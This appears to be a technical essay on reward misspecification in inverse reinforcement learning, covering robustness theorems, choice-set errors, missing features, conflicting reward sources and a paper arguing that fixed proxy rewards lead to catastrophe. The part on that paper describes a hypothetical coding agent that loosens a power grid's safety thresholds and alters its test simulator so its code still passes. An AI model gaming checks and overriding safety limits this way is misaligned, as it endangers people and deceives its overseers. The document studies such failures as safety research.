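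*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how much such errors matter. Let f be the assumed model of the person's behavior and g their actual behavior, both functions from rewards to policies. If the true reward is r*, the program receives the policy g(r*) and returns some reward r̂ with f(r̂) = g(r*). The main condition for f to be ε-robust to g is that r̂ always lies within ε of r*.

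The distance between two rewards is measured by replacing each with the smallest reward that differs from it only by potential shaping and redistribution, scaling both replacements to length 1, and taking half the distance between them. It is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. Most pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, so a guarantee that the distance is at most 0.5 is of little use.

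*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that an error in the model of a person's behavior is harmless if and only if the person acts exactly as the model predicts for some reward equivalent to the true one. For example, a wrong guess about how noisy a Boltzmann-rational person is does no harm, because it only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant.

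A designer who fixes the units loses this protection, however. In an earlier example, people picked the middle route over the straight one 88 per cent of the time, from which the program inferred a patch penalty of about 2. If their choices depend only a quarter as strongly on the return as the program assumes, the true penalty is 5 and the outer route is best.

Errors in the discount factor are worse, because changes to a reward that cancel at one discount factor don't cancel at another. Adding 900 at one step and subtracting 1,000 at the next leaves the return unchanged at a discount factor of 0.9 but raises it by 10 at 0.89. Skalse and Abate prove that no error in the discount factor is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5. They prove the same for errors in the transition model. For example, a program that wrongly assumes a slippery floor may infer that a person wants to go left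 when the person wants to go right.

A small change in the observed policy can cause just as large an error in the inferred reward. If we multiply a reward and its opposite by a tiny number, a Boltzmann-rational person acts almost at random under both, so the two policies are nearly the same even though the rewards are at the maximum distance of 1.

These results describe the worst case, and the distance measure can make them look worse than they are. Someone who acts almost at random because little is at stake also loses little if the program gets their preference backwards. The discount example depends on enormous rewards that nearly cancel. If the designer can limit the added and subtracted amounts to 100, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor changes the return in that example by at most 1. As Skalse and Abate note, restricting the set like this helps only if the true reward stays inside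 it.

Better behavioural models should reduce the problem. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models caused large errors in the inferred reward and more accurate models reduced them. Learning the model and the reward together from the same behaviour is much harder. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out degenerate answers. For example, a person who walks around the patch could be a competent planner who dislikes it, or could like it and plan as badly as possible.

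### Options the person never considered

A program can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A program that assumes the shopper also considered the cheap ones concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

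In their model, a person with reward r chooses option c from a set C with probability

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · return of c under r) / Σ exp(β · return of c′ under r),

where the sum runs over all c′ in C. The robot uses the same formula with its own assumed set, so a wrong set changes the denominator.

A wrong assumption about which routes a person considered can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the patch in the grid is harmful, but a person believes that the rows above are blocked. The person could walk straight to the goal or take one step back on the way, which would add two steps and two patch entries. The person walks straight. With β = 0.5 and an even prior, this choice should raise the probability that the patch is harmful to 58 per cent. A program that assumes the person chose between the straight, middle and outer routes lowers it to 1 per cent, because it treats the walk as a rejection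 of two safer routes that the person never considered.

Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four 20-by-20 gridworlds containing lava. A simulated person gave the best demonstration from their own list of options, and the robot interpreted it using a different list. Regret is the return the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's list, and it is negative when the robot with the wrong list did better. Each row of the table covers 24 randomly generated cases.

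| Who has the best option on their list | How the lists differ | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Robot's list is too short | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Both | Robot's list is too long | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| Both | Each has options the other lacks | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| Only the robot | Robot's list is too long | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Only the robot | Each has options the other lacks | 2.06 | 6.38 |

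The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes didn't change what the robot did. The high mean in the last row comes from a few cases with very large regret, the worst being 24.7. That row is the only one where the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list, as in the patch example.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming that a person considered too many options. The table supports this only weakly. The small gain from a long list in the second row is well within the noise, and it requires the person to have considered the best option, which people who overlook some options often haven't. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only walks that ended at the goal, although a walk that avoided the lava and never reached the goal was better. The robot assumed a longer list that included that walk, and the robot's regret was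 0.67.

### A feature missing from every candidate

Many methods describe the reward as a weighted sum of known features. Suppose the true reward is

r*(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) − c · ψ(s, a),

where φ contains the features on the designer's list and ψ is one that the designer forgot. Whatever weights the program considers, every candidate reward ignores ψ.

In the grid, let φ count steps and arrivals at the goal, and let ψ count patch entries. The straight route has the highest return under every candidate that rewards the goal and penalises steps. Maximin, minimax regret and expected return all choose it, with a computed regret of zero. If the patch is harmful, the true regret is 9. A wider range of weights for steps and the goal makes no difference.

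Demonstrations can make things worse. If a person takes the outer route to avoid the patch, a program that doesn't represent patches can explain the six extra steps only by inferring that steps carry no penalty or are rewarded. An agent that plans with this reward in a grid without a patch gains nothing by taking a shorter route. If the designer has fixed the step penalty at 1, no candidate makes the outer route optimal, so the reward set is empty. This at least shows clearly that an assumption is wrong.

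### Sources that contradict each other

Combining sources by intersection or by Bayes' rule works if all of them are right. Suppose a written reward puts the patch penalty at 0 and demonstrations put it at 5, each with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.5. Multiplying the two likelihoods gives a penalty of 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.35, so the program assigns nearly all its probability to values that are extremely unlikely under either source alone.

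Intersecting sets reveals a conflict between sources if the intersection is empty, but not if the sets barely overlap. If one source allows penalties from 0 to 2.1 and another from 2 to 5, the intersection runs from 2 to 2.1. Such a narrow range may well mean that one source is wrong, even though it looks like very precise evidence.

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof argue in *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (2021) that a program should become less certain when its sources conflict. Their example is Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but usually eats cake. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), simulates one agent for each source's reward, mixes the agents' trajectories in a random proportion, and infers a reward that would produce the mixture. Repeating this with other proportions gives a distribution over rewards.

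An agent that follows any one reward in MIRD's distribution provably does at least as well, under the true reward, as an agent following the worse of the two sources, even if the true reward isn't in the distribution. But the guarantee is modest, and MIRD can miss a good compromise. For example, if one source leads to the straight route and the other to the outer route, an even mixture does worse than the middle route whether or not the patch is harmful.

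MIRD also assumes that one source is right about everything. A variant called MIRD-IF allows each source to be wrong about different features. It considers every way of taking each feature's weight from one source or the other, which gives 1,024 combinations for ten disputed features, so it can handle a feature that only one source left out.

A small cooking gridworld shows the drawback of this extra breadth. One source assigns a reward of 3 to cake and 0 to toast, the other reverses these, and both assign 1 to pasta. Cake and toast require turning the flour into dough, while pasta requires plain flour. If one source is right, the agent should make dough. If both are wrong about their favourite, the true reward may favour pasta, and the agent should leave the flour alone until it learns more. No method can do the right thing in both cases. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that only the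 methods that allowed for the second case kept the flour.

### The price of a larger set

Demonstrations give a similar choice. Kim and colleagues, who need only a declared limit ε on each demonstrator's shortfall, prove that imperfect demonstrators can still identify the reward well. Let d* be the occupancy measure of the truly optimal policy. Under every reward left in the set, this policy falls short of the best return by at most

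min over mixtures (d, ε) of the demonstrators of ( ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε ),

where ‖d − d*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. A second theorem needs no demonstrator close to d*, as long as the demonstrators are varied enough to rule out every misleading reward. They also construct cases in which maximum-entropy and ranking methods stay wrong by a constant amount while this bound goes to zero.

Both theorems assume that the true reward lies within the declared limits. Declaring a larger ε makes this more likely but also enlarges the set. The table shows what happens in the grid when a person walks the middle route and no upper limit was set on the patch penalty in advance. It considers only the three single routes.

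| Declared ε | Penalties kept | Maximin choice | Minimax regret choice | Its largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | Middle or outer | Middle | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 5 | Outer | Middle | 1 |
| 4 | 0 to 8 | Outer | Middle | 4 |
| 8 | 0 to 12 | Outer | Outer | 6 |

If the true penalty is 7, only the last two rows include it. The price is a weaker guarantee and eventually a longer walk.

Protecting against forgotten features can stop the agent from acting. Suppose the agent may also stay at home for a return of 0, and an unlisted feature might add a penalty of up to u to any cell except the start and the goal. The outer route passes through nine such cells, so its worst return is 2 − 9u. This falls below 0 once u exceeds 0.22, and maximin then keeps the agent at home. Minimax regret keeps the agent at home only at larger values of u, because staying there has a regret of 8 if nothing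 is harmful. Among the single options, it picks the middle route until u reaches 1.2, and then staying at home.

A fallback policy avoids some of this loss because the designer can keep a smaller set and abandon it when the evidence contradicts it. Freedman and colleagues recommend switching to a safe baseline policy whenever a person makes a choice that the robot's model rules out. The agent could also switch when the intersection is empty. If the fallback in the grid is the outer route, the agent gives up 4 or 6 points when the patch is harmless, depending on the route it would otherwise have taken.

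However, only a visible contradiction triggers the fallback. The person who walked the middle route despite a penalty of 7 did nothing that the program had ruled out, so the fallback was not triggered. Staying with the fallback is safe whatever the reward set contains, but any departure from it again depends on the set being right.

### The argument that a fixed proxy needs too many bits

A designer who discovers one of these mistakes can usually correct it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, from March 2026, argues that such corrections won't be enough for a very capable agent, because there are too many possible mistakes to correct in advance.

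In this model, the designer first chooses a proxy reward r̂ that scores outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy score. The true reward r* of each outcome lies between −1 and 1.

The definition of catastrophe depends on two baselines. V₀ is the best expected true reward of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A robot with such a policy probably falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. V̄ is the expected true reward when a fully capable agent maximises the best reward function chosen without such information. This agent would rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose and destroy most of what people value, so the paper takes V̄ and σ̄, the standard deviation of the true reward in this case, to be close to zero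 and V₀ to be much higher. An expected true reward counts as catastrophic if it is below a threshold V†, which lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀.

The main theorem gives the least information about r* that r̂ must contain to avoid catastrophe:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · KL( V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2 ).

Here I is the mutual information in bits, and KL is the KL divergence between two biased coins with these probabilities of heads. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these chances. The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that they don't depend on which outcomes the environment makes attainable.

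A simplified case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose 1 per cent of outcomes are safe, with a true reward of 1, and the rest have a reward of 0. The outcomes are divided at random into 1,000 groups, only one of which will be attainable, and the agent will bring about that group's highest-scoring outcome. The designer doesn't know which group it will be, so the proxy needs a good chance of ranking a safe outcome first in each group. A 50 per cent chance requires at least 2.3 bits of information per group, or about 2,300 bits for all of them. A designer who provides this information by answering yes-or-no questions would have to answer at least 2,300.

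The paper illustrates the danger with a coding agent that runs software for an electricity company. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The designer could forbid either trick after seeing it, but could not forbid every trick that a sufficiently capable agent might find.

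The theorem alone doesn't show that the number of bits required is impractical. With V† at 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 at 0.001 and p at one in a million, the requirement is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. The paper gets much larger numbers by estimating that describing one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes and that the designer would need millions or billions of safe outcomes. For the KL factor to reach even one terabyte in this example, V̄ + σ̄/2 would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

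### Does robust selection escape the argument?

Most of the criteria for choosing under reward uncertainty don't escape it. Planning with the mean reward means maximising a fixed proxy, and the paper's proof begins with exactly this case. Maximin looks different, but suppose that each policy leads to one certain outcome. The worst score of an outcome o over a reward set R is then

r_min(o) = min over r in R of r(o),

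which is again a single reward function that the designer fixed in advance. A maximin agent maximises it, so the theorem applies. The same reasoning covers CVaR and the percentile criterion, because each assigns a fixed score to every outcome. Minimax regret falls outside the theorem, since the best achievable return depends on the environment, but this doesn't make it safe.

A designer can be certain that the true reward is in the set R by including every reward between −1 and 1. If the agent then maximises its smallest improvement over the harmless reference policy, which has value V₀, it does at least as well as that policy, even though the designer has supplied no information about the true reward. But any change in the outcomes does worse than the reference under some reward in R, so the agent does exactly what the reference policy does. To gain more, the designer must remove rewards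 from R, and the guarantee then holds only if the true reward isn't among those removed.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* reaches a compatible conclusion about limited capability. It considers an agent that a KL penalty keeps close to the best uninformed policies, and proves that if those policies sometimes differ in true value, some proxy and some strength of optimisation give a better result than V₀, even with very little information in the proxy. The theorem doesn't specify how strong the optimisation should be.

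The assumption most open to criticism is that outcomes have independent rewards. Real outcomes resemble one another, and one sentence from the designer can rule out a vast number of them. In response, the paper groups outcomes with the same reward into clusters and argues that p stays tiny if all outcomes in a cluster are attainable together or not at all. That condition is implausible for broad clusters. If a cluster contains ten billion outcomes and each has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, at least one of them almost certainly is. The factor 1/p then drops from a billion to about 1.

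The paper's best defense is that a broad cluster of safe outcomes is hard to describe to an agent that searches for exceptions. For example, the description "the grid runs as it does today and passes its tests" also covers the outcome with the altered simulator. I think this defense is strong if the agent can find nearly every exception but weak otherwise, so the theorem is a better argument for limiting capability than for giving up on specifying rewards.

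The theorem also assumes that the designer never revises the proxy. The paper suggests that agents should keep learning what people want, partly by asking them. This would help an agent whose calculations show that it is uncertain. But the program that assumed an optimal walker and kept only penalties from 1 to 4 computes a regret of zero for the middle route, so it has no reason to ask whether the penalty might be 7.
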